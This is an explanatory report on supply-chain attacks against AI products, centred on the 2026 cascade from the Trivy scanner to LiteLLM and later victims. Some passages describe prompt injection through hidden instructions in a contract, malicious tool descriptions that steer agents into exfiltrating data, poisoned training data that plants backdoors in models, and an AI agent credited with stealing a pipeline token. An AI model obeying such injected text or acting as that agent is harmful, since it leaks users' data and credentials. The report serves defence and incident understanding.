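# Supply-chain attacks on AI systems, and how customers learn of breaches that begin in developer tools

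## The software an AI product is built from, and what a supply-chain attack on it is

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service that they trust and get from someone else. The attacker tampers with something a supplier delivers, and the supplier's normal deliveries then carry the altered version to everyone who relies on it. Such attacks predate the current wave of artificial intelligence, but AI products give attackers many places to tamper, because the company selling the product writes only a small part of the code that runs in it. The rest comes from open-source projects, model providers, cloud services and the makers of developer tools.

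Whoever supplies a component is upstream, and whoever uses it, directly or through others, is downstream. At the downstream end, the vendor makes the AI product, the customer contracts for it, and the user is anyone who uses it or whose data it holds. A compromise far upstream can put a user's data at risk even if the user has installed nothing.

### From source code to user

For example, a small vendor might sell an assistant that searches and summarizes contracts. Its customers are law firms, and its users are the lawyers and the people whose names and salaries appear in the contracts.

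The vendor's developers write the code specific to their product. For other functions, such as opening PDF files or connecting to a database, they install packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish for reuse. A package that other software needs in order to run is called a dependency. Developers download packages from public package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone may publish on PyPI. Its staff and volunteers remove malware when they find it, but PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) leaves the decision to trust a package to the person installing it.

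Packages have dependencies of their own. If the vendor installs a PDF reader that needs a font library, the installer fetches both. The font library is a transitive dependency, which nobody at the vendor chose. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the dependencies in a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the transitive packages add 309 million, nearly four lines for every line in the projects themselves. Few products would use all 48 projects, and Cesarano and Monperrus describe the stack as representative rather than exhaustive. They also did not trace the dependencies of components written in C and C++, so the totals for the stack are too low.

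Packages come in numbered versions, and by default an installer takes the newest compatible version available when it runs. Pinning prevents this by fixing a dependency to one exact version or file hash, so that it cannot change unnoticed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. PyPI advises projects to pin with hashes, above all in the systems that build and release their software.

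Container images, which package a program with what it needs to run, carry labels called tags. Some tags, such as "latest", float, meaning that the image they point to can change. On October 21, 2026, attackers got a malicious version into the official release of LiteLLM, a widely used program for sending requests to AI models. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, image tags including "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" were affected for about two and a half hours. An operator could have chosen "main-stable" out of caution. On PyPI, the Python package index, the attack affected people who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying an exact version.

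Once a developer finishes a change to the contract assistant, it goes to the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds, signs and publishes software, also known as CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). The pipeline installs the dependencies, runs a security scanner over the code, builds the container image and sends it to the servers. To do this unattended, it needs credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that give a person or program access to a system. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that pipelines hold credentials to package registries, model registries, container registries and production clusters, often all in one place. An attacker who controls the pipeline can insert code into the product and still produce a valid signature, because the legitimate system does the signing. Provenance, a signed record of which source and which build system produced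 a piece of software, has the same weakness.

The tools in the pipeline therefore matter as much as the packages in the product. The vendor never ships its scanner to a law firm, but the scanner runs a few pipeline steps away from the keys for publishing the software the firm uses.

### The parts that AI adds

Much of this applies to any web service. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the supply chain of an AI system into four layers, and most of what is specific to AI is in data acquisition, training and inference.

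| Layer | What happens there | Examples of software | What an attacker could tamper with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Developers collect, clean and label data | Apache Kafka, Apache Spark, Label Studio | Web pages, datasets, labels |
| Model training | Developers turn data into models, or adapt existing models | PyTorch, PEFT, mergekit | Model files, adapters, training code |
| Integration and inference | Developers connect a model to prompts, documents and tools, and serve it to users | LangChain, vLLM, Guardrails AI | Gateways, tool servers, prompt templates |
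| Cross-cutting substrate | Shared systems build, package, deploy and monitor everything else | containerd, Argo CD, OpenTelemetry | Build pipelines, base images, credentials |

The substrate is the most ordinary layer and also the largest, with 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the 48 projects and most of the transitive packages. A compromise there can affect the data, the training and the running product at once.

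The contract assistant may use one company's model to summarize and another's to search. Rather than write separate code for each, its developers install an AI gateway, which is software that sends requests to many AI providers and holds the keys for all of them. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* describes one interface to more than 100 models, with a gateway that a company can run on its own servers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a gateway handles a request. The application sends the request with a credential issued by the gateway. The gateway checks the caller, selects a provider account, attaches that account's real key, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage. The application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. Inside the gateway, the prompt, the response and everything that passes to and from tools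 are in plain text, including the contracts the assistant handles.

One host therefore holds the keys to every provider and the text of every conversation. An attacker who gains access to it can spend the vendor's money at each provider, read what users send, and alter the answers, and from the outside the altered answers look the same as the provider's own. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), an account of a gateway at one large organization, lists this concentration of risk as a limitation of the design and requires the gateway to meet the security standard of the most sensitive workload it serves. One argument for accepting the risk is that a company without a gateway has to give provider keys to each of its applications, so the keys can leak from more places.

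Agents extend the supply chain further. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system, built on a language model, that keeps state over several turns, carries out plans and changes its surroundings through tools or other agents. A coding agent writes code, runs commands and installs packages on a developer's behalf. It makes decisions about dependencies that used to be the developer's, and it can often access the developer's credentials.

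An agent usually finds its tools through a tool server, and the common standard for these is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server presents each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a format for inputs. The description goes into the model's context as trusted text, so whoever writes it can steer what the model does next. An attacker can therefore do with a sentence of English what would take malicious code in ordinary software. Chu notes that an agent cannot tell a malicious server from a legitimate one, and that hidden instructions in a description can cause it to send out private data. Agents also install skills, which are packaged capabilities from third parties. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats skills as executable extensions, and a vendor that lets its agents install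 them has in effect opened another package registry.

A vendor that downloads a model instead of renting one takes on a different risk. Some common model file formats can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the program that loads the file carries them out. Python's pickle format, for example, rebuilds saved objects by following steps stored in the file. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, with payloads that would run code on any machine that loaded the models. The attack works even if the victim never queries the model. Using formats that store only numbers protects against this attack, as does loading unfamiliar files in an isolated environment, if the isolation holds.

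Neither measure protects against a model with harmful behavior built into its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Two training runs with the same code on the same machines give different weights, so an outsider cannot rebuild a model and compare hashes. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher posted, but not how the publisher made or obtained it. Experiments have shown that a maliciously trained model can pass standard tests and still misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen. An attacker can produce such a model by tampering with its training data, without access to the developer's systems. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that poisoning a dataset gathered from the web was practical for $60, and that tampering with 0.01% of the data could install a backdoor in one type of model trained on images and text.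 These were demonstrations by researchers, whereas the gateway and package attacks have real victims.

A vendor that rents a model can pin every package in its product, but it can't pin the model its customers are paying for. The provider alone decides which weights to use for each request, and the vendor typically has no copy to fall back on.

### What counts as a supply-chain attack

Official definitions of a supply-chain attack differ in breadth. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2021), requires at least two attacks, one on a supplier and a second that uses the first to reach the assets of a target, which may be the final customer or another supplier. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly, as any incident in which an adversary exploits vulnerabilities in the intended target's supply network.

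ENISA's test is easier to apply, but it leaves out counterfeits. If someone uploads a malicious package under a well-known package's name, or a name close to it, ENISA does not count the case because nobody has broken into a supplier. This makes little difference to a company that trusted the name, installed the fake and lost its keys. The broader definition serves customers best. It counts any attack that reaches its victims through software or a service they trust and get from someone else. Someone must have tampered with or counterfeited a component upstream, and the delivery, which can be a new installation or an update, must have brought the result into the victim's own systems or accounts. SecurityWeek, summarizing guidance from NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists hijacked updates, subverted code signing and compromised open-source code as the common techniques.

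An ordinary flaw in a dependency falls outside the definition, because no one planted it. ENISA's example is Centreon, a French maker of monitoring software. For three years attackers broke into French IT providers through outdated, internet-exposed copies of Centreon's program. The flaw was unintentional, and the attackers had not breached Centreon itself. A customer should respond to an ordinary flaw by installing the newest version as soon as possible, but in a supply-chain attack that version may contain the malicious code.

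Prompt injection works on the model's input. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe the indirect form as malicious instructions in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, that the application later puts into the prompt. Suppose the other side in a negotiation sends a law firm a contract containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the client's other files. If the assistant does so, the firm has a serious breach even though every package in the product is exactly what its maker published. A supply-chain attack on a tool server can also deliver a prompt injection, if the attacker rewrites the description of a tool that the vendor has already installed.

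The third related kind of incident is a data leak at an outside service provider, where the term "supply-chain attack" is used least consistently. In March 2021 it emerged that attackers had taken passenger data that airlines kept on the servers of SITA, an IT company that works for them. Air India, Singapore Airlines and Malaysia Airlines all reported breaches. ENISA counts this as a supply-chain attack because the customers' data was the goal. Under the definition above, it is a leak as long as nothing harmful traveled from SITA into an airline's own systems. The airline then has to find out whose data SITA held and tell those people, but it has no infected machines to clean. Air India also reported an intrusion into its own network, where one computer was named SITASERVER4, and ENISA could not establish whether the attackers had got in through SITA. If they had, Air India was the victim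 of a supply-chain attack in the strict sense too.

### From SolarWinds to LiteLLM

The attack on SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network-management software, made the term "supply-chain attack" familiar. According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Russia's foreign intelligence service began breaching the company's networks in September 2019. It did a dry run with test code, and from February 2020 it hid a backdoor in a file that went out with updates to the Orion product. SecurityWeek reported that the intruders had compromised Orion's automated build environment and pushed out malicious updates between March and June 2020. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received one, and later said that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100. A customer is exposed if an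 attacker could have reached its data, keys or software, whether or not they did. All of the nearly 18,000 customers were exposed, and each had to investigate to learn whether it had been hacked. The case showed that a vendor's official update can carry an attack, and that the vendor may learn of it from someone else. The security firm FireEye detected an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020 and afterwards informed SolarWinds.

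Attacks on AI developers' packages followed. Between December 25 and 30, 2022, people who used the standard installer on Linux to install the nightly test build of PyTorch, a library for building AI models, received a false copy of a dependency named torchtriton. Someone had registered the name on PyPI, and the installer gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's own index. PyTorch reported that the false package, once imported, sent away environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. Users of the stable release were not affected. In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package. PyPI traced the first releases to a cache used by the package's build pipeline, and the second round to an old PyPI token that no one had revoked. The releases installed a cryptocurrency miner and were available for more than 12 hours, according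 to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*. In 2026, attackers also used the credentials they stole. In March they moved from a compromised scanner to LiteLLM, exposing an estimated 2,500 organizations, though SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) cautions that the estimate still needs independent verification. In October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version, as Wang (2026) acknowledged for the company in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. That version was downloaded about 49,000 times, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could access, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The download count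 does not show how many organizations were breached, and no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by then.

### Who knows whom along the chain

Several parties stand between the maintainer of the font library and the person whose salary appears in a contract. The maintainer publishes the library on PyPI, the makers of the PDF reader build on it, the vendor builds on the PDF reader, the law firm contracts with the vendor, and the client hires the law firm. Each usually knows only the next link in the chain. People can install from PyPI without an account, so the maintainer sees download counts but no names. The vendor knows the law firms because it invoices them, but it may have seen their clients' names only as text in documents. The law firm knows the vendor but little about the vendor's suppliers. ENISA observes that for software the existence of a supply chain can be "completely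 hidden to the end user".

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list those models. A maintainer who discovers a malicious release also has to find what was built from it, although no attacker was involved in the LAION-5B case.

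Suppliers may not know the cause of a breach either. In the 24 supply-chain attacks that ENISA studied from 2020 and the first half of 2021, two thirds of the suppliers did not know, or did not disclose, how the attackers had got in. A supplier warning others about a poisoned package therefore often has an incomplete account of the attack and no list of whom to warn, and the warning stops at the first party that fails to recognize the package as one of its own 11,508 packages.

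## How credentials stolen from one tool open the next

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM in March 2026 stole its publishing key through a security scanner they had poisoned five days earlier. In a cascading compromise like this one, malware in one tool collects credentials from the machines where it runs, and the attackers use those credentials to poison the next tool. Any victim that publishes software can become the next source of malware, whereas the SolarWinds attackers used one vendor's update to reach chosen targets.

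PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which attackers alter a widely used package, steal publishing tokens from developers who install it, and use the tokens to alter more packages. The cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials, so it depends less on how many machines the malware reaches than on whether one of them holds credentials for publishing popular software. Attackers can still sell credentials from the other machines or use them to steal data.

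A group called TeamPCP carried out the March attacks. According to *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group appeared in late 2025, planted malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools and extorted its victims.

### Why a security scanner can be the way in

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. Developers run it to find known vulnerabilities in their software before they release it. The vendor of the contract assistant might well run it because a law firm asked.

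A scanner has to read what it checks. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out that the tools attacked in this campaign all need broad read access to credentials, configuration files and environment variables (settings that a running program can read). Scanner users also have a good reason to install the newest version, since an old one may miss recent flaws.

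The poisoned scanner could steal keys only from companies that took the precaution of scanning their code. This is a poor argument against scanning, because the damage depended on what else the scanner could read. On a machine without publishing keys, it would have found none to steal.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The cascade began in late February 2026, when an attacker exploited a misconfigured build pipeline at Trivy and stole a privileged access token. The pipeline ran on GitHub, the site where Trivy's developers keep their code in projects called repositories. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw and says TeamPCP only used the access later, but Snyk counts the agent among TeamPCP's own tools.

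Aqua was right to replace its credentials on March 1, but it did not replace them all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attacker may have seen the new tokens. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also traces the March attack to this incomplete replacement.

At 17:43 UTC on March 19, TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines, to malicious code. It did the same with all seven tags of a related installer. Four minutes later it built a malicious release of Trivy itself, version 0.69.4. Trivy's normal release system then distributed this version to several container registries and as Linux packages, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

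Choosing a version by its tag is a common precaution, but it did not protect developers who used trivy-action, because the attackers had redirected the tags to malicious code. Pinning to a hash would have kept the old code in place.

The malware read the memory of the running build process, searched the places where credentials are usually stored, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled Aqua's. If the transfer failed and the malware had found a usable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there for the attackers to collect.

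The attackers next released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, among npm packages from March 20 to 22. The worm used each npm token it stole to find the packages that token could publish, then republished them with the malware inside. It kept each package's original description so that nothing looked different. Datadog lists 28 affected packages from one publisher and 16 from another, and regards the worm's spread as the campaign's first major expansion.

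On March 23, the attackers compromised two GitHub pipeline components and two editor extensions from Checkmarx, which, like Aqua, sells security tools. One of the pipeline components runs KICS, a scanner for infrastructure configuration files. Checkmarx has confirmed that credentials obtained through the Trivy attack gave the attackers access to its GitHub repositories (The Hacker News, 2026).

LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy. The poisoned scanner found the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, and on March 24 the attackers used it to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. On March 27 they published two malicious versions of a package from Telnyx, a telephony company. PyPI traces those releases to a token exposed through Trivy as well.

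The attackers stole credentials from both Checkmarx and LiteLLM through the Trivy compromise. LiteLLM would therefore have been exposed even if they had left Checkmarx alone, although the dates suggest that each attack led to the next. The strongest technical evidence that one group carried out all three attacks is a public encryption key that, according to Snyk, researchers at the security company Wiz found in the malware from Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM.

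Security companies disagree about whether the group was targeting AI companies. CloudSEK (2026), a threat-intelligence company that also sells protection for AI systems, describes the campaign as probably the largest supply-chain attack to target AI infrastructure. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and that LiteLLM was compromised through its developer tools. The order of events supports Trend Micro's conclusion, since the attackers first attacked general-purpose tools and LiteLLM was one of many projects that ran Trivy. But compromising LiteLLM gave them a route to machines holding keys for several AI providers.

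### What the malicious versions did

Both LiteLLM versions carried the same malware. It collected environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also took tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The Hacker News reported that Unit 42 found the malware read the variables in which developers usually keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

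The malware encrypted the data so that only the attackers could read it, and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project. Someone had registered the domain the day before. The malware then installed a backdoor called "System Telemetry Service", which checked every five minutes for more programs to run. If the malware found a Kubernetes token, it read the secrets it could reach and tried to install the backdoor on every machine in the cluster. Removing LiteLLM afterwards therefore did not remove the backdoor or invalidate the stolen credentials.

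The two versions triggered the malware differently. In 1.82.7, it was inside the code of LiteLLM's gateway and ran when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 added a small .pth file to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads .pth files whenever it starts, normally to get the locations of other packages, and also executes certain lines in them. The malware therefore ran whenever Python started in that environment, even if nothing used LiteLLM. Running pip, Python's package installer, could trigger it, as could a code editor that starts Python in the background.

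A company checking its exposure therefore had to find out whether anything on its developers' machines had installed LiteLLM, perhaps as a transitive dependency, even if the developers did not use it themselves. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor, after the plugin had pulled in LiteLLM. His computer ran out of memory because each Python process the malware started triggered the startup file again, which started another process. The attackers had not intended this, and without their mistake the malware could have run unnoticed for longer.

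McMahon opened a public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, 73 accounts posted 88 comments there within 102 seconds, burying the discussion. The attackers then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account, which they had also taken over, to close the report. Developers continued the discussion in a second report and on the forum Hacker News.

Hash checks did not protect people who installed the new version, because the attackers had published it with a genuine token. Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have helped either, since the project found no malicious code in its main branch.

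PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs did not pin a version. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found that 88% of the 2,337 packages he identified as depending on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the official container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies. The company's hosted service was also safe.

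### The three causes LiteLLM named

LiteLLM's chief executive and its chief technology officer gave their explanation a few days later. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three contributing factors:

- **A shared build environment.** All steps of the pipeline ran in one environment, so a compromised component could reach credentials meant for other steps.
- **Static credentials.** The keys for publishing to PyPI and to container registries were stored as environment variables, and they stayed valid until someone revoked them.
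- **An unpinned scanner.** The pipeline installed whichever version of Trivy was current, and so installed the poisoned one.

The attack on LiteLLM relied on three weaknesses, and fixing any one of them could have stopped it. Pinning Trivy to a clean version by its hash would have kept the malware out of the pipeline. Isolating the scanning step would have let the malware run but kept the publishing keys out of its reach. Short-lived credentials would have expired soon after being stolen, although malware that acts at once can still use them. Isolation gives the broadest protection of the three because it also works when a pinned version turns out to be malicious. LiteLLM began fixing all three weaknesses within days, but attackers compromised its releases again in October by another route.

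Accounts of the last step differ. CloudSEK wrote that LiteLLM's poisoned build produced and published the malicious versions, while LiteLLM's early evidence suggested that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. When The Hacker News asked about this, CloudSEK answered that the accounts describe different stages of one attack. The theft of the token and its later use were different stages, but CloudSEK had originally written that the build itself published the versions. According to the Python packaging community's advisory, the token leaked through Trivy and the attackers then used it to upload the two versions, which supports LiteLLM's account.

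### How long, and how many

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, a figure widely repeated, including by CloudSEK and The Hacker News. Snyk says about three hours. PyPI, which ended the exposure by quarantining the package, says it did so at about 13:11 UTC, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload.

PyPI's figure is the one to use because it comes from the organization that imposed the quarantine and fits the other known times. SOCRadar's timeline puts the quarantine at about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon opened his report. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the supposed 40 minutes had passed. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 UTC that day to check for the malicious versions.

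The download count also depends on the time window. Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, whereas PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one build system may download the same package many times a day.

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a reconstruction of who had been exposed, based on data the attackers had collected. Its headline figures were more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines, but the second was mislabeled. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that the 434,000 are captured files and transfers of stolen data, and that one file corresponds roughly to one job run. A single pipeline can run thousands of jobs.

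A second company, Hudson Rock, reached the same conclusion in its analysis, *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). It described a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 captured records of pipeline runs to 2,488 corporate domains.

*Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a figure of 2,500 in the article itself. The headline's lower figure probably comes from a narrower selection of the same data. SOCRadar worked with 2,188 organization records and says the gap depends on which records include details that identify an owner.

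| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 minutes | Availability of the packages, too short by PyPI's account | LiteLLM |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | Time from first upload to quarantine | PyPI |
| About 3 hours | The same period, with a later estimate of the quarantine | Snyk |
| More than 2,500 | Organizations potentially exposed | CloudSEK |
| 2,488 | Corporate domains matched to captured pipeline runs | Hudson Rock |
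| 2,188 | Organization records analyzed one by one | SOCRadar |
| About 434,000 | Captured files and transfers | CloudSEK, as corrected |

SOCRadar's analysis also shows that 2,085 of the 2,188 organizations (95%) appear in the data before March 24, when no malicious version of LiteLLM existed yet. The first record dates from 18:05 UTC on March 19, eighteen minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy release. Most of these organizations must therefore have lost data through an earlier stage of the campaign, and the timing points to Trivy. The timestamps rule out GitGuardian's (2026) claim that all the data was stolen during the 40 minutes when LiteLLM was compromised, and they make "the LiteLLM breach" a misleading name.

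Not every organization on the list is a confirmed victim. A high-confidence match from CloudSEK means the firm is confident whose system a file came from, but it does not show that anyone used a stolen credential. Its entry for Volkswagen, for instance, has 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets. In a case Hudson Rock describes, a developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the pipeline belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Other files contain passwords and cloud keys but nothing that identifies an owner, so some exposed companies are missing from every list.

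Among the leaked credentials in the records, SOCRadar found cloud keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) from 321 organizations, OpenAI keys from 157, and Docker tokens, which can give access to container images, from 55. An organization that lost a publishing credential has to check its recent releases as well as its systems, because attackers may have used the credential to publish a malicious release, as they did with Trivy.

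### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, an AI startup valued at $10 billion, supplies training data that its contractors help to produce to AI companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The cascade had spread through software, but at Mercor it could also reach customers through the files they had entrusted to the company, even if they did not use LiteLLM themselves.

Mercor has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it and that it contained the unauthorized activity. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* describes Mercor settings found in the stolen archive, including keys for Anthropic's models, the project-management service Linear and the monitoring service Datadog. This is good evidence that the credentials left Mercor, but Hudson Rock says only that attackers "likely" used such data to get in. A stolen Anthropic key would let someone use the models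 through Mercor's account, but it would not give access to Anthropic's own systems.

The size of the theft is much less certain. Hudson Rock cites unnamed reports that attackers moved through Mercor's systems and took about 4 terabytes of data. The data reportedly included 939 gigabytes of source code, recorded video interviews, database records with the Social Security numbers and biometric data of more than 40,000 contractors, and possibly AI training methods. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claims to have sold all of the data to Chinese enterprises. Extortionists have a financial reason to exaggerate a theft, and outsiders can't easily verify a private sale.

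Meta paused a major data contract with Mercor, which shows that it took the risk seriously but does not establish that the attackers obtained its data. If the stolen files include training methods, they could reveal how Mercor's customers develop their models, which is as much a concern for OpenAI and Anthropic as for Meta. Plaintiffs have filed several class-action lawsuits against Mercor, but their allegations are not court findings.

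CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers compromised one of the European Commission's AWS accounts through the Trivy attack and took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The evidence is weaker for S&P Global, a financial-data company, and Guesty, which makes property-management software. Hudson Rock found credentials from both companies in the archive, but the reported 250 and 700 gigabytes are claims by the ransomware group Vect.

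### The second cascade: Nx Console and GitHub

Two months later, in May 2026, attackers used the same method against GitHub itself. They published a poisoned version of Nx Console, an editor extension for developers who use the Nx build tool. It was online for about 18 minutes. Krebs reports that a GitHub developer installed an extension that TeamPCP had compromised, and that the group then claimed at least 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, which hold the company's own code. That number first came from the attackers, but there is other evidence for the breach itself. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) lists GitHub among the campaign's downstream victims.

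In March the malware had found most of its credentials in build pipelines. An editor extension runs on a developer's own computer, usually with the developer's permissions, and can reach the accounts the developer is logged in to. Isolating a company's build steps doesn't prevent this. The 18 minutes were much shorter than the 79 minutes before PyPI received its first report about LiteLLM in March, so a registry relying on user reports at that pace would have acted too late.

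By then the attackers were also recruiting others, who could continue the cascade without them. In May someone published the source code of the third version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that TeamPCP members used to spread malicious code through open-source packages. TeamPCP soon announced a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack using the worm. According to Krebs, TeamPCP said it would score entrants by downloads of the packages they compromised, which encouraged attacks on the most popular ones. The security firm Dataminr reported that TeamPCP also intended to buy any useful access the entrants gained.

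### The charges in Australia

On August 27, 2026, Australian police announced charges against two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. Police allege both men were principal participants in TeamPCP. Martin reports that the younger man faces eight charges and the older six. The alleged offenses include unauthorized modification of data, supplying data to commit a computer offense and dealing with the proceeds of crime. The maximum sentences add up to 82 years, though courts often let sentences run at the same time. No court had ruled on the allegations when police announced them.

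The police estimates are lower than CloudSEK's. At a press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the Australian Federal Police estimated that more than 1,000 organizations had potentially been compromised and that the group had stolen more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Investigators had already seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and expected to identify more victims as they went through it.

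An FBI representative called one of the men the group's alleged leader. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP is a community of skilled individuals rather than a crew with a single operator, and the FBI said it was investigating other people in several countries. The stolen data had also begun to circulate before the arrests. SOCRadar had seen a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes from the campaign. Stolen credentials work for any buyer until their owners revoke them, and the FBI had warned in July that affiliated criminals were likely to use these long after the theft.

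## How users are exposed when a vendor's tools are compromised

People who use an AI product rarely install the scanners and packages its vendor relies on. When attackers poison one of those tools, the risk to users depends on what the vendor's machines could access, and users usually have only the vendor's notice to judge it by. In these notices, vendors often use the same few words, such as "affected", "impacted" and "compromised", for very different situations.

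### Exposure, compromise, data breach and harm

| State | What has happened | Example from the contract assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An attacker could have reached data, keys or software, whether or not they did | A poisoned scanner ran in a pipeline that held the database password |
| Compromise | An attacker gained control of a system, an account or a key | The attacker copied the password |
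| Data breach | Someone without authorization obtained data | The attacker used the password to copy the contracts |
| Harm | Somebody is worse off as a result | A criminal used the names and salaries to defraud the people in the contracts |

Each state, such as "compromised" or "exposed", applies to a particular system, key or set of data, so a single attack can produce several states at once. If malware runs in the vendor's build pipeline, the pipeline is compromised and the keys stored there are exposed, but the contracts may be neither compromised nor exposed.

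The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon, counts a security incident as a breach only after "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data to an unauthorized party. By that test, more than 22,000 of the roughly 31,000 incidents it examined were breaches. Third parties, such as suppliers of software and services, were involved in 48% of those breaches. The count is cautious because it leaves out any theft that nobody detected.

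Some accounts of breaches overstate what happened. In April 2026 an attacker obtained secrets that customers had stored with Vercel, a hosting company. OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents, classed the breach as "realized harm" on the day Vercel disclosed it. Customers were already replacing the stolen credentials, but the entry names no one who had lost anything through their use. Vendors' notices are more often too vague. When OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that its signing keys "were impacted", readers could not tell whether someone had copied the keys or merely could have.

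### Four routes to people who installed nothing malicious

Users are exposed most directly through a compromised update. They install a genuine release from the vendor, as SolarWinds' customers did, and it contains malware even though its signature is valid.

To forge a vendor's software, an attacker steals the key the vendor uses to sign its programs and signs a malicious program in the vendor's name. The vendor's real product is unaltered, so the attacker still has to get people to download the forged one, for instance through an email or a fake website.

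An attacker can also take data that the vendor holds, as in the theft from Mercor. The user's own computer is then unaffected, so the user has nothing to uninstall or update.

Customers often store secrets with a vendor so that its service can reach their other systems. A thief can use those secrets to enter the customers' databases and cloud accounts. Customers can stop this by replacing the secrets if they learn of the theft in time.

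### What a signature proves on a Mac

A developer who distributes Mac apps outside Apple's App Store gets a certificate from Apple, called a Developer ID, that ties the developer's identity to a pair of cryptographic keys. The developer signs each app with the private key, and any Mac can check the signature with the public one. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a valid signature proves that nobody has tampered with the app since the developer built and signed it. The Mac also follows a chain of certificates from the developer's back to Apple's root certificate, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Code signatures* (2020) explains. To forge a signature, an attacker needs the private key as well as the certificate, which is public. Companies commonly write "certificate" when they mean both.

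Notarization is a separate check in which Apple scans a submitted app for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. By default, Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that decides whether a downloaded app may run, requires both a signature and notarization. A thief with a stolen signing key could produce a valid signature but would still need a ticket from Apple.

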